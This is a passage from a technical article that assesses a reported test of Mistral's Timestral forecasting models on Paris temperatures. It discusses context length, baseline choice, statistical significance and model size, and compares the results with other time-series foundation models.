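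One summer of history is much less informative if Labbe's formula has a yearly cycle, because it covers only a quarter of that cycle. A model that continued the summer's pattern into autumn could then have a large error even if its forecast was reasonable given the data. If the formula has only a daily cycle, the summer contains about 92 complete cycles, and a poor forecast would be hard to blame on a lack of data.

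Ebrahim and colleagues compared TimesFM-3, one of Timestral's closest rivals, with classical methods on 7,200 series from nine known processes. They varied the length of the history between 24, 48, 96 and 200 values, and each method forecast the next 12. They fixed this design before producing any forecasts.

Some of the series came from a seasonal ARIMA process with a 12-step cycle and a gradually changing seasonal pattern. Automatic ARIMA, software that selects and fits an ARIMA model, had the true formula among its options. With four or more cycles of history, it was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3, so TimesFM-3 was at least that far from the best possible forecast. The comparison somewhat favored automatic ARIMA, because it received the length of the cycle in addition to the past values that TimesFM-3 received.

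With two cycles of history, the classical software often fell back on models without a seasonal pattern, which caused its largest failures. For each classical method, there was at least one combination of process and history length where its error was at least 2.2 times that of the best method. TimesFM-3's error never exceeded 1.31 times that of the best method.

Short histories thus favoured the foundation model in this study, whereas Labbe's 209M model lost when it had only one summer of weather. The baselines can explain much of the difference, because automatic ARIMA needs several cycles to estimate a seasonal pattern, while "repeat yesterday" needs only one day. The results for TimesFM-3 also don't show how Timestral would perform, because none of the other four foundation models that Ebrahim and colleagues tested was as robust. TimesFM-3 itself was not robust at longer horizons. On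 a growth curve that had levelled off, it and two other foundation models forecast a decline at steps 25 to 48.

### Forecasts that are too flat

Generated data also show whether a model has found the right pattern. Ghoroghchian and colleagues found that forecasts from Chronos-2, Moirai and Datadog's Toto tended to stay too close to the historical average when the data had trends or cycles. They measured how often forecasts erred towards that average, where 0.5 is ideal, and got 0.69 for Chronos-2, 0.66 for Toto and 0.80 for Moirai. All three also forecast exponential growth poorly. According to *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (2026), the developers of the original Chronos had already reported that it underestimated trends when the context was too short.

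A flat forecast can be correct. The best possible forecast for a noisy cycle leaves out the noise, so it varies less than the outcomes do. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes simulations with different amounts of noise. In the noisiest simulations, even the most skilful forecaster kept less than a tenth of the target's amplitude when its forecasts were scaled to minimize error. On real data, it is hard to tell whether a forecast is flat because the series is unpredictable or because the model missed a pattern, but on a noiseless trend or wave, flattening is clearly an error.

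### Putting the answer in the input

Another way to set a known floor is to give the model the answer as an additional input. *Investigating Simple Target-Covariate Relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS* (Berthelier, Baranova and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, used this method. TabPFN-TS is a forecasting model adapted from one that learned from millions of artificial regression problems, predicting one column of a table from the others.

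One experiment used an exact copy of the series as the covariate, including the part to be forecast. The lowest possible error was therefore zero, but each model had to infer from the history that the two series were the same. The table gives the mean squared errors on hourly electricity use, after rescaling.

| History and horizon | Chronos-2 | Chronos-2 with the answer | TabPFN-TS | TabPFN-TS with the answer |
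|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours, 24 hours | 1.372 | 1.025 | 2.173 | 0.812 |
| 168 hours, 24 hours | 0.195 | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.042 |
| 1,344 hours, 336 hours | 0.204 | 0.009 | 0.237 | 0.006 |

With one day of history, the answer reduced Chronos-2's error by 25%. With a week of history, it reduced the error by 76%. The weights and the horizon were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the context alone.

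Berthelier and colleagues also tested the models on forecasting the sum of two artificial series, with both series available as covariates. They generated one set of series with KernelSynth, a method Amazon used to produce training data for Chronos-2. Even so, TabPFN-TS was more accurate than Chronos-2 at every context length when the horizon was 24 steps. With 672 values of history and a horizon of 672, Chronos-2 was more accurate, with an error of 0.029 compared with 0.368 for TabPFN-TS. A synthetic test at one horizon can therefore give a misleading ranking for another.

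These experiments show that a model can score well on a benchmark and still fail on a very simple relationship, though they don't measure how well Timestral uses covariates, which it handles differently. Ghoroghchian and colleagues found the same failure on random walks. When they gave Chronos-2 a covariate that revealed the future exactly, its error relative to the last-value rule fell only from 1.02 to 0.98.

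### Resemblance to the training data

A newly generated series can still resemble the series a model was trained on. Mistral pre-trained Timestral on synthetic series with the same ingredients as Nixtla's formula. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) lists similar ingredients in the synthetic training data of Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5. If Labbe's generator was of this kind, a good result would show that Timestral can recover a type of pattern it was trained to recover.

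When Ghoroghchian and colleagues trained Chronos-2 further on exponential series, its percentage error on such series fell by more than half. But training it on series from all 28 generators together brought only small overall gains. They suspect the architecture limits these gains, though they say longer training or a different training method might help.

The benefit may also depend on how much history the model has. *SynForecast* (2026) compares two small forecasting models with and without synthetic pre-training, using data from the M4 forecasting competition. Pre-training improved accuracy by up to 34% when histories were short but gave no advantage with the full history. A short synthetic series with a familiar shape could therefore make a pre-trained model look better than it would on an unfamiliar real series.

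Success on generated series shows that a model can extract a pattern when one exists, but not that a real series contains such a pattern or that the pattern will continue. Ebrahim and colleagues therefore added real data to their comparison. On 1,000 monthly series from M4, TimesFM-3 was about as accurate as the entries ranked fifth to seventh and less accurate than the top four. On 101 economic series recorded after the end of the models' documented training data, its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the classical methods.

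## The Paris weather test: one summer of history against three years

Real temperatures have no known formula, so Labbe could judge the models' weather forecasts only against simple baseline rules. Labbe found that with one summer of context, the 209M model did worse than "repeat yesterday". With three years, it beat every baseline by a third, and the 20 MB model did as well.

The rule "repeat yesterday" uses only the previous day, so its error was the same in both runs if Labbe tested both contexts on the same days. If that error was 3 °C, for example, the 209M model's error was above 3 °C with one summer of context and at most 2 °C with three years, so the longer history reduced it by more than a third. If the test days differed, part of the change could come from the weather, because some weeks are easier to forecast than others.

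### Recent weather and data leakage

A model can't have learned temperatures measured after its training ended. Labbe published his results only five days after Mistral released the weights. Those days would have given him about five daily values or 120 hourly ones, so he probably tested on some earlier days too. The model can't have learned those temperatures either if they were measured after Mistral finished collecting its training data.

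The date matters because forecasting models are often trained on weather archives. Amazon trained Chronos-2 on 225,280 WeatherBench series at hourly, daily and weekly resolution, according to Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025) in *Chronos-2*. GIFT-Eval's accompanying pretraining data include ERA5, a global reconstruction of past weather that covers Paris. *t0* (2026), a paper on The Forecasting Company's models, reports that the developers left ERA5 out because it was so large and uniform.

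Another way to avoid testing a model on data it trained on is to use an obscure dataset. Graser (2025), in *The quest for a fair TimeGPT benchmark*, concluded that TimeGPT had probably trained on a popular set of New York bicycle counts. She then searched Austria's open-data portal for a less familiar dataset and chose one from Vienna, recorded in 2019. Even an obscure dataset may have been in a model's training data, a risk that testing on temperatures measured after training eliminates.

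The test days are fresh, but the three years of context reach back to 2023, and Timestral may have trained on some of those temperatures. That training wouldn't reveal the test values, but it could in principle teach a model the usual seasons in Paris. The loss with one summer of context gives little sign of this, since a model that recognized Paris and remembered its seasons would have needed the extra years much less.

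The history and the test values should also come from the same source. The GitHub user clombion downloaded 3,653 days of Paris weather from Open-Meteo, a free weather-data service, and compared two of the underlying data products. They differed by more than 1 °C on 6% of days, which is enough to matter in a test where typical errors are only 2 or 3 °C. Switching products shortly before the start of the forecast could create an artificial jump in the data that makes every method less accurate.

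### Why "repeat yesterday" is hard to beat

A warm day in Paris is usually followed by another warm day. Let r again be the correlation between departures from the normal temperature h days apart. If the departures follow an AR(1) process, as in the synthetic test, the best forecast of the departure h days ahead is r times the latest one. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) of this forecast is √[(1 + r)/2] times that of "repeat yesterday".

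The largest possible reduction in RMSE is therefore 1 − √[(1 + r)/2] relative to "repeat yesterday" and 1 − √(1 − r²) relative to climatology. The table gives both for a day-to-day correlation of 0.8.

| Days ahead | r | Largest gain over "repeat yesterday" | Largest gain over climatology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 5% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 9% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 13% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 19% | 6% |
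| 7 | 0.21 | 22% | 2% |

For positive r, the best forecast beats "repeat yesterday" alone by at most 29%. Its gain over the better of the two rules is much smaller, because one rule does well whenever the other does poorly. At a single horizon, that gain is at most 13%, when r is one half. If a tester pools the errors from several horizons, the limit rises to about 16%.

Labbe's margin of a third exceeds all of these limits. The limits apply to RMSE, and to MAE if the errors are normally distributed. If Labbe compared mean squared errors without taking the root, the limits would be 50% against "repeat yesterday" alone and 25% against the better of the two rules at a single horizon. A third would then be possible against "repeat yesterday" at five days or more, but not against both rules.

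So a model that used only the normal for the date and the latest day's departure from it couldn't be expected to beat a good set of baselines by a third. Either Timestral used more information from the history, or the baselines lacked a good climatology, or the test days happened to suit the model.

### What hourly data would change

The extra information could be the readings from the latest hours. If the data were hourly, a "repeat yesterday" forecast made at midnight would predict 1 a.m. from a reading that is already 23 hours old, while a model could start from the midnight reading.

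Suppose that departures from the normal daily curve have a correlation of 0.98 from one hour to the next, and therefore 0.62 over 24 hours. The best forecast then has an RMSE 77% below that of "repeat yesterday" for the first hour, 29% below it after 12 hours and 10% below it after 24. Over the whole day, the reduction is 30%. That figure depends little on the assumed correlation, since 0.97 gives 31% and 0.99 gives 29%.

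A margin of a third would therefore be unremarkable for hourly forecasts one day ahead. A forecaster who knew only the usual daily pattern and how far the latest reading departed from it would come close to that margin. The loss with one summer of context would be surprising, because a summer of hourly values contains many daily cycles.

### What one summer leaves out

With daily values, the missing seasons could explain both results, but only if the forecasts reached far enough ahead. We can estimate how far using the yearly wave from the synthetic example, which has an amplitude of 8 °C. We assume that the wave peaks on 20 July, that daily departures from it have a standard deviation of 3 °C and a day-to-day correlation of 0.8, and that the forecast is made on 31 August.

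One forecaster has data only from June to August and uses the summer average as the normal temperature for every date. The other uses the exact yearly cycle. Both shrink the latest departure from normal by the right amount. The table gives their RMSE in °C.

| Days ahead | "Repeat yesterday" | Forecaster with one summer | Forecaster who knows the yearly wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.83 | 1.80 |
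| 7 | 3.83 | 3.35 | 2.93 |
| 30 | 5.43 | 5.48 | 3.00 |

The one-summer forecaster predicts roughly the summer average, but by 30 September the normal temperature is 4.6 °C lower. "Repeat yesterday" has a small advantage because 31 August is already 1.2 °C cooler than the summer average. At this horizon, the one-summer forecaster loses narrowly to "repeat yesterday", and the forecaster that uses the yearly wave beats it by 45%, the same pattern as in Labbe's test.

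The pattern disappears at one day ahead. The one-summer forecaster beats the rule by about 4%, and knowing the whole yearly wave raises this to only 5%. If Labbe forecast daily values one day ahead, the lack of autumn data can't explain the loss. In that case, either the model used its 92 values poorly or the difference was small enough to be chance. The margin of a third would be even harder to explain.

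Timestral may do better or worse than the one-summer forecaster in this example. It could have learned in training that a series that rises and then starts to fall often keeps falling. It could also give the latest departure too little weight, like the models that Ghoroghchian and colleagues found to forecast too close to the historical average. If the test days fell within the same summer as the context, the season matters much less, because the normal temperature would hardly have changed.

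Three years of data cover every season three times, so the model always has data from earlier years for the season it is forecasting. That is 1,095 daily values or about 26,280 hourly values. Le Fil IA reports that Timestral accepts at most 32,768 values, so three years of hourly data take up 80% of its limit. Half-hourly data would come to 52,560 values and wouldn't fit.

Some rival models couldn't use all three years of hourly temperatures. Ansari and colleagues trained Chronos-2 for contexts of up to 8,192 steps, and t0's developers cut longer series to their last 8,192 values in their benchmark runs. With that limit, either model would use less than one year of hourly data. All three models could use the full history of daily values.

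### Experiments with context length in other models

The t0 developers tested how much a short context increases forecast error, using t0-alpha, a 102M-parameter predecessor of t0-beta, on 12 of GIFT-Eval's configurations. They kept only the most recent values of each series, with caps from 64 to 8,192, and compared the CRPS. With a cap of 1,024 values, the error was within 5% of the error at the highest cap, and with 4,096 it was within 1%.

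With a context of 64 values, the error rose by 42% for hourly series but by only 3.7% for series that were daily or slower. According to the paper, this is because 64 daily values contain several seasonal cycles, while 64 hourly values don't. For example, 64 values cover about nine weekly cycles of a daily sales series, but fewer than three daily cycles of an hourly series.

That 3.7% is a poor guide to daily temperatures, because their main cycle lasts a year and one summer covers only a quarter of it. Measured in cycles, 92 daily temperatures are a shorter history than 64 hourly values of electricity demand, and a short context substantially reduced accuracy on that kind of series.

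Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, varied the context and kept the horizon fixed. One of their series was the hourly load on Poland's power grid in 2024 and 2025, which they chose because it was too recent for the models to have trained on. They measured error as a percentage of the average of the forecast and the outcome. When Chronos-2 forecast the next 24 hours, its error fell by about a third, from 6.70% with 120 hours of context to 4.4% with 624, with no change to its weights. The shorter context covers five days, less than a full week, while the longer one covers nearly four weeks.

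Their second series was a count of vehicles at a road junction in Romania, recorded every second. The error of Google's TimesFM fell from 36% with 180 seconds of context to 21% with 1,260, then rose to 22.5% with 2,460. *t0* reports a more extreme case on a series of Covid deaths, where t0-alpha was 22% more accurate with the last 64 values than with all 182, because the early pandemic was a bad guide to what followed.

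More history can therefore hurt a forecast when the pattern in the series has changed. Paris is warming, but one July there resembles another far more than the first months of a pandemic resemble later ones, so older years of temperature data should usually help.

Michael and colleagues found that a longer context helped TiRex only a little on daily prices of a fund that tracks the US stock market. As the context grew from 25 values to 509, TiRex's error at a horizon of five days fell from 1.40% to 1.26%. Over nearly the same range, the error of the historical mean rose from 2.50% to 14.83% because the mean included ever older and lower prices. A longer history can thus widen a model's lead by weakening a baseline. In Labbe's test, this couldn't have happened with "repeat yesterday", but it could have happened with a historical mean if that mean covered one summer at first and then three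 full years.

Training also limits how much context a model can use. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Building Energy Systems using Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that errors in forecasting building occupancy were high with 48 hours or less of history and fell as the context grew to five working days, or 480 time steps. The model was trained on contexts of up to 512 steps, and the paper recommends staying within that range.

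Ansari and colleagues extended that range for Chronos-2 by training it first with contexts of up to 2,048 steps and then with up to 8,192. The second stage improved its scores, particularly on GIFT-Eval, which has many high-frequency series with long cycles. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) illustrates the same effect with forecasts from models using 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 steps. The models with shorter contexts could miss a cycle altogether.

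These experiments make Labbe's result believable. Context helps most when it adds a cycle that the forecast needs, and the gain can be as large as a third. But none of the experiments compares a quarter of a yearly cycle with three full cycles, so they don't show how large the effect should be for Paris temperatures.

### Whether the baselines had three years too

Three years of data also make better baselines possible. A tester can average the values for the same date across the three years or repeat the value from a year earlier. Labbe's claim that the model beat everything by a third is much stronger if his baselines included rules like these.

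The forecast 30 days ahead shows how much the choice matters. When departures have a standard deviation of 3 °C, the best possible forecast has an RMSE of 3.00 °C. The last column gives that forecast's margin over each baseline.

| Baseline, 30 days ahead | RMSE | Margin of the best possible forecast |
|---|---|---|
| "Repeat yesterday" | 5.43 °C | 45% |
| Same date last year | 4.24 °C | 29% |
| Average of the same date over three years | 3.46 °C | 13% |
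| The same average, taken over 15 neighbouring dates | 3.21 °C | 6% |

The baseline in the last row still takes only one line of code. If Labbe used it at a long horizon, a margin of a third would be far larger than is possible in this example, and he should look for a mistake or a lucky test period. If his only baselines were "repeat yesterday" and the mean of the whole history, any model that recognized the seasons could easily beat them by a third.

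At shorter horizons, a better rival combines climatology with persistence. Let c(t) be the climatological average for the date of time t. The forecast is

ŷ(T+h) = c(T+h) + r[y(T) − c(T)]

This forecast starts from the normal temperature for the target date and adds the part of today's departure from normal that should remain. The tester has to estimate r from the history, so it isn't strictly a naive baseline, but the estimate takes only one more line of code. In the AR(1) example with a known yearly wave, it is the best possible forecast. A foundation model that clearly beat it would be using information in the temperature history beyond the season and the latest departure.

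With only one summer of history, the 209M model had 92 days of data and "repeat yesterday" used only one of them, so the baseline can't have won by having more information.

### How many independent days the test contains

Labbe's weather test covers one city, and the errors on neighbouring days are correlated. A cold spell that neither method predicts causes errors several days in a row, so thirty daily forecasts provide less evidence than thirty independent ones.

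Suppose a model's absolute error averages 0.3 °C less than the baseline's over 30 days, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. If the days were independent, the standard error of the average would be 1.5/√30, or 0.27 °C. Chance could easily produce an advantage of 0.3 °C, which is only slightly more than one standard error.

Correlation between days increases the uncertainty. If the differences have a correlation of a from one day to the next, and it shrinks by the same factor with each further day, n days provide roughly as much information as n(1 − a)/(1 + a) independent days. With a = 0.5, the 30 days are equivalent to 10 independent days, and the standard error rises to 0.47 °C, which is larger than the advantage. The tester would need about 300 days for an advantage of 0.3 °C to reach two standard errors.

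A margin of a third is easier to confirm, especially if the baseline's errors are large. With 10 effective days, a third is about two standard errors (1 °C) if "repeat yesterday" misses by 3 °C on average, but about one standard error (0.5 °C) if it misses by 1.5 °C.

Longer horizons reduce the evidence further. Seven-day forecasts made on consecutive days share six of their target days. Michael and colleagues avoided this overlap by moving the starting point forward by a full horizon each time. A month of weather then gives only four week-long forecasts.

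The standard tool for this problem is the Diebold–Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. For each forecast, the tester calculates the difference d between the two methods' losses, such as their absolute errors. The test statistic is the average difference divided by a standard error that allows for correlation:

DM = d̄ / √(V/n), with V = γ(0) + 2[γ(1) + γ(2) + … + γ(h−1)]

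Here γ(0) is the variance of the differences, and γ(k) is the covariance between differences k steps apart. The sum stops at h − 1 because errors at least h steps apart should be unrelated if the h-step-ahead forecasts are good. If the two methods are equally accurate in the long run, DM roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so values beyond about ±2 are rare.

In the example, γ(0) is 1.5², or 2.25. If the correlation starts at 0.5 and halves each day, V is about 6.75, provided the horizon is long enough to include most of the covariances. DM is then 0.3/0.47, or 0.63. Two equally accurate methods would differ by at least this much in about half of such tests. The test also tends to produce too many false positives when there are few forecasts, so a tester with a month of data should apply a small-sample correction.

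Benchmarks reduce the effect of chance by covering many datasets. For fev-bench, Ansari and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals from bootstrapping, which recalculates a result on many random resamples of the data. The intervals for Chronos-2's lead over every other model they compared excluded a tie. Such intervals can be wide even on GIFT-Eval, where *t0* reports that t0-alpha beat TiRex on 51% of the 97 configurations, with an interval from 40% to 61%.

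Labbe could bootstrap blocks of consecutive days in the same way, but Paris data can't show how the models would do in another climate. Testing several nearby cities would add less evidence than testing the same number of distant ones, because nearby cities share the same warm and cold spells. A year of forecasts would be more useful than a second French city, since it would include periods when the normal temperature rises and when it falls.

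### Comparison with real weather forecasts

Anyone who needs to know tomorrow's temperature in Paris can use a weather forecast instead of Timestral or "repeat yesterday". Weather services estimate the current state of the atmosphere, including pressure, wind and humidity around the globe, and calculate how it will develop. AI weather models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast start from the same kind of estimate, but predict how it will develop using patterns learned from decades of past weather.

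For the next few days, both kinds of model are much more accurate than persistence or climatology. They use data on the current state of the atmosphere, which can include a cold front over Brittany that hasn't yet changed the temperature in Paris. The limits on improvement calculated above assume that the forecaster knows only past temperatures in one place, so they don't apply to weather models.

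The advantage of weather models shrinks at longer horizons. Open-Meteo's *Previous Model Runs API*, which describes an archive of old forecasts, notes that successive forecasts vary more wildly beyond six or seven days. At a month ahead, the current state of the atmosphere is much less useful for predicting a particular day's temperature, and a good climatology is hard to beat. If Labbe's forecasts reached that far, the smoothed three-year average would be a more demanding comparison than weather models.

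A tester could compare Timestral directly with weather models using Open-Meteo's archive, which stores what the models predicted for each date one day ahead, two days ahead and so on. The tester could take the forecasts for Labbe's test days at the same horizon and calculate their MAE alongside Timestral's. The errors should be measured against station measurements, because the historical data that clombion used rely partly on the forecasting model of the European weather centre ECMWF. Scoring that model's forecasts against those data would make them look more accurate than they are.

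In *Forecasting Extreme Day and Night Heat in Paris*, Berk (2025) presents purely statistical forecasts from station data as a complement to climate models, with finer local detail, valid estimates of uncertainty and much less computation. He notes that a widely used climate model divides the atmosphere into cells roughly 100 km wide, while a weather station represents an area closer to 10 km.

Timestral can combine the two approaches. Mistral lists weather forecasts among the future inputs Timestral accepts, so a user could supply the official regional forecast and use Timestral to adjust it to one station. The tester would have to supply forecasts already available at the forecast origin, because measured temperatures from the test days are the values the model is supposed to predict.

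Such inputs don't always help. Adding forecasts of demand and of solar and wind power cut t0-alpha's error on German electricity prices by 51%, but adding weather increased its error by 15% on a series of 15-minute electricity data.

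## The small model against the large one

With three years of Paris weather as context, the smallest Timestral model Labbe tested (20 MB) matched the largest (837 MB). He also tested a third model, which must have been the 28M or the 123M one, but he doesn't name it in his summary.

### Speed and accuracy by size

Mistral timed the models on a server processor with eight threads. Each model forecast one day ahead from three weeks of 15-minute data (2,016 values, or 63 tokens). For the two middle models, the table converts Mistral's relative speeds into milliseconds and gives file sizes calculated at four bytes per parameter.

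| Model | Weights | Time per forecast | GIFT-Eval relative MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5M | 20 MB | 10 ms | probably 0.66–0.71 |
| 28M | 112 MB | about 28 ms | below 0.698 |
| 123M | 492 MB | about 105 ms | 0.659 |
| 209M | 837 MB | 140 ms | 0.658 |

The largest model has 42 times as many parameters as the smallest but takes only 14 times as long to produce a forecast. Both are fast enough for one city's weather, but the difference could decide which model is usable in a factory that needs new forecasts for 50,000 sensors every 15 minutes. Running one forecast after another on this processor, the 5M model would finish in about 8 minutes and the 209M model in nearly two hours.

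The range for the 5M model is inferred from Mistral's claims. Mistral says that no public model forecasts better than a Timestral model of the same size or larger. Reverso, a 2.6M model, has a relative MASE of 0.711, so the 5M model's should be lower if Mistral's comparison included Reverso. It should also be higher than the 123M model's 0.659, because Mistral says the larger models are more accurate. The 5M model's average error on GIFT-Eval is then at most about 8% higher than the 209M model's, so a close result between them on one series is not surprising.

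### Even smaller models

Reverso's score comes from a comparison of small models published with raws-labs' *TinyCast*, a forecasting model from August 2026. TinyCast has 146,505 parameters, about 1,400 times fewer than the largest Timestral model, which has 209M. Its relative MASE on GIFT-Eval is 0.774, meaning its error is 23% lower than that of seasonal naive. The 209M model's error is 15% lower than TinyCast's and 34% lower than that of seasonal naive, so TinyCast achieves about two-thirds of the larger model's improvement over seasonal naive.

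TinyCast saves parameters by calculating the lengths of a series' cycles instead of learning to recognize them. It splits the history into waves of different frequencies and uses a significance test to find up to four that stand out from the noise. It then groups values from the same point in each cycle to build a seasonal profile, which a small neural network uses in the forecast.

The next table adds some of the other small models from that comparison and larger ones listed in *TimeTron-v2-33M*, which describes another small forecasting model.

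| Model | Parameters | GIFT-Eval relative MASE |
|---|---|---|
| TinyCast | 0.15M | 0.774 |
| Reverso-Small | 0.55M | 0.726 |
| Reverso | 2.6M | 0.711 |
| Toto-2.0-4m | 4.1M | 0.757 |
| YingLong-6m | 7.3M | 0.880 |
| Chronos-Small | 46M | 0.892 |
| Chronos-2 | about 120M | 0.698 |
| Chronos-Large | 710M | 0.870 |

Across model families, parameter count is a poor guide to accuracy. YingLong-6m has 50 times as many parameters as TinyCast but a higher error. Chronos-2 has about a sixth as many parameters as Chronos-Large, from Amazon's older generation, but its error is 20% lower.

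Within a family, larger models are usually better, but the gains are small. Chronos-Large has 15 times as many parameters as Chronos-Small, and its error is 2.5% lower. The 2.5-billion-parameter version of Toto 2.0 is about 600 times as large as Toto-2.0-4m, and its error is 8% lower.

The training method can matter much more than size. TimeTron, which has 33.5 million parameters, was trained to imitate Chronos-2's internal representations, but its error is 26% higher than Chronos-2's. Timestral's 28-million-parameter model is smaller than TimeTron and beats Chronos-2.

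Good small models can also take little compute to train. *Tiny-TSM* (Birkel, 2025) describes a 23M-parameter model that one person trained as a side project, in less than a week on a single GPU. On a variant of GIFT-Eval, it had a lower mean squared error than every other foundation model in the comparison at medium and long horizons, and it was competitive at short ones.

Birkel attributes the advantage at longer horizons largely to a training loss designed for those horizons and a technique that gives the model more history than its context limit normally allows. The technique forecasts thinned-out versions of the series and interleaves the results. If the model takes every second value, for example, the same number of inputs covers twice as much time. Part of this small model's success therefore came from a longer history, which fits Labbe's emphasis on context.

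### Why size may not show on one series

A model's parameters hold what it learned in training, and forecasting a regular series with a long history may require little of it. In the earlier example of daily temperatures with a yearly wave, the best possible forecast depends on only four numbers: the average level, the size and timing of the wave, and the correlation from one day to the next. Three years of data are enough to estimate them reasonably well. The model must have learned how to make these estimates, but 5 million parameters are probably plenty.

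Unpredictable weather also hides differences between good models. If a model's avoidable error is unrelated to the unpredictable part of the weather, then

RMSE = √(unpredictable part² + avoidable part²)

Suppose the unpredictable part of the error is 3 °C, and the avoidable part is 0.6 °C for the small model and 0.3 °C for the large one. The models' RMSEs are then 3.06 and 3.01 °C. The large model's avoidable error is half the small model's, but its total error is only 1.5% lower.

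A benchmark with many domains gives a large model more chances to be useful. The large model may have learned rarer patterns, such as sudden bursts of web traffic or sales that stop and restart, that a small model lacked the capacity to learn. If its error is 20% lower than the small model's on a quarter of the tasks and the same on the rest, its geometric average is about 5% lower. The two models could therefore tie on Paris temperatures and still be about 5% apart on the leaderboard.

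Related series and covariates may also favour larger models, because the model has to learn which inputs matter and how long their effects take to appear. The gap between TinyCast and the 209M model is wider on fev-bench, which includes tasks with covariates. raws-labs reports a relative MASE of 0.819 for TinyCast there, compared with 0.605 for the 209M model, so the larger model's error is 26% lower.

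But TinyCast can't use covariates, so that gap can't be attributed to size alone. *t0* also notes that models limited to a single series, such as TiRex, still rank near the top of fev-bench. The claim that covariates require a large model is plausible but has little direct support so far.

### How small a difference the test could detect

A short test can easily miss a small difference between two models, so finding no difference does not show that they are equally accurate. A gap of a few percent between two Timestral models is much harder to detect than a margin of a third over the baselines.

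If both models are off by about 2 °C on average, they will often miss the same cold spell, so the daily difference between their absolute errors should vary less than the difference between a model's and a baseline's. If the daily difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and 30 correlated days again count as 10 independent ones, the standard error of the average difference is 0.16 °C. A 95% confidence interval then extends about 0.31 °C either side of the result. Even if the two models' measured errors were identical, the small model's true error could plausibly be 15% higher or lower than the large model's.

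The largest gap inferred from GIFT-Eval, 8%, would be 0.16 °C here, or about one standard error. The tester would need about 230 days to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The tester could claim that the models are equally accurate to within 5% only if the confidence interval were entirely within 0.1 °C of zero. That would take about 290 days, even if the measured difference were zero.

The MAE of the median forecast can also hide a difference between the models, because it doesn't measure the accuracy of the other 20 quantiles that Timestral returns. On GIFT-Eval, the 209M model's error is 15% below TinyCast's on MASE but 18% below it on the measure that scores the whole distribution. A user who needs to estimate the chance of a 38 °C day should compare the high quantiles before choosing the smaller model.

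### Was the model the variable?

Labbe's title says "the model was not the variable." To test this, we need to separate the effects of model size and context length. His summary gives three of the six possible results.

| Model | One summer of context | Three years of context |
|---|---|---|
| 5M | Not in the summary | Matched the 209M model |
| 28M or 123M | Not in the summary | Not in the summary |
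| 209M | Lost to "repeat yesterday" | Beat every baseline by a third |

The bottom row shows how context affects the large model. The right-hand column compares the sizes, but only with a long history. The most important missing result is the 5M model's error with one summer of context. Suppose "repeat yesterday" has an MAE of 3 °C, and the 209M model's MAE falls from 3.3 °C with one summer to 2 °C with three years. The 5M model's MAE with three years would then also be 2 °C, but its MAE with one summer could be very different.

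| Possible case | 5M with one summer | 5M with three years | Gain from longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size makes no difference | 3.3 °C | 2.0 °C | 1.3 °C |
| The small model needs more history | 4.5 °C | 2.0 °C | 2.5 °C |
| The small model copes better with little history | 2.7 °C | 2.0 °C | 0.7 °C |

In the first case, the title's claim about size is correct. In the second, a larger model partly makes up for a short history, so size matters to anyone who has only a few months of data. In the third, the user could have beaten the "repeat yesterday" baseline with one summer of data by choosing the smaller model.

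The third case seems the least likely. The four models share a training recipe, so they learned from the same kinds of series. If that training led the 209M model to forecast that the summer pattern would continue, it probably did the same to the 5M model, which would produce the first case. If the 209M model lost because it used the summer's data poorly, the 5M model would probably do no better, which would produce the first or second case.

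TinyCast gives some support to the idea that context matters more than size. According to raws-labs, it is only as accurate as seasonal naive with 64 values of history and recovers two-thirds of its full accuracy by 512. Its error therefore falls by roughly 23% between 64 values and its full context of 2,048. The 209M model has 1,400 times as many parameters, but its error is only another 15% lower. In Labbe's test, the longer history reduced the 209M model's error by more than a third if the test days were the same, far more than the gap of up to 8% between the largest and smallest Timestral models on GIFT-Eval.

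So for Paris temperatures, a user with one summer of data should probably look for older records before trying a larger Timestral model. The choice of model can still matter. With three years of data, the model's error was a third lower than the best baseline's, so replacing it with any of those rules would have raised the error by at least half. Models from other families may also handle short histories differently. Ebrahim and colleagues found that TimesFM-3 was more robust to them than four other foundation models.

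The missing results, from three model sizes run with two context lengths every day for a year, would take two to three minutes to compute at the speeds Mistral reports. Runs with three years of hourly data would take longer, because that history fills 822 tokens instead of the 63 in Mistral's timing test. All six combinations should forecast the same days. Adding contexts of six months, one year and two years would show whether the improvement comes gradually or only once the history includes a full yearly cycle.

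## Other tests of forecasting models against simple baselines

Like Labbe's 209M model, the large forecasting model TimesFM-3 has lost to "repeat yesterday". TimesFM-3, one of Timestral's closest rivals, did so on a series of website visits, seven weeks before Labbe published his test. Larger studies suggest that such losses are common under certain conditions, although the best pre-trained models beat simple rules on most data.

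### Website visits and rental bicycles

The Stochastic Parrot's *Yesterday Beat the Foundation Model* (2026) describes the TimesFM-3 test. The Stochastic Parrot is a machine-run news site with articles written by AI models, so this report uses only its measurements. The test series was the site's own 26 daily arrival counts from 6 to 31 August 2026. Google released TimesFM-3 on 31 August, so the model can't have been trained on these figures.

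| Forecast | MAE (arrivals per day) | Mean percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 39.94 | 52.5% |
| Yesterday's value | 39.50 | 55.5% |
| Same weekday of the previous week | 72.00 | 109.2% |

TimesFM-3's MAE was 1% higher than that of simply repeating the previous day's value, but its percentage error, which gives more weight to misses on quiet days, was lower. The result is effectively a tie. The article mentions seven held-out days, and if the MAE covers those days, the difference in error adds up to about three arrivals over the week.

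The weekly rule did badly because it copied a mid-August spike into the following week. TimesFM-3's error was 45% lower than the weekly rule's. On a leaderboard that used the weekly rule as its baseline, these forecasts would therefore look like a large success, even though they were no better than repeating yesterday's number.

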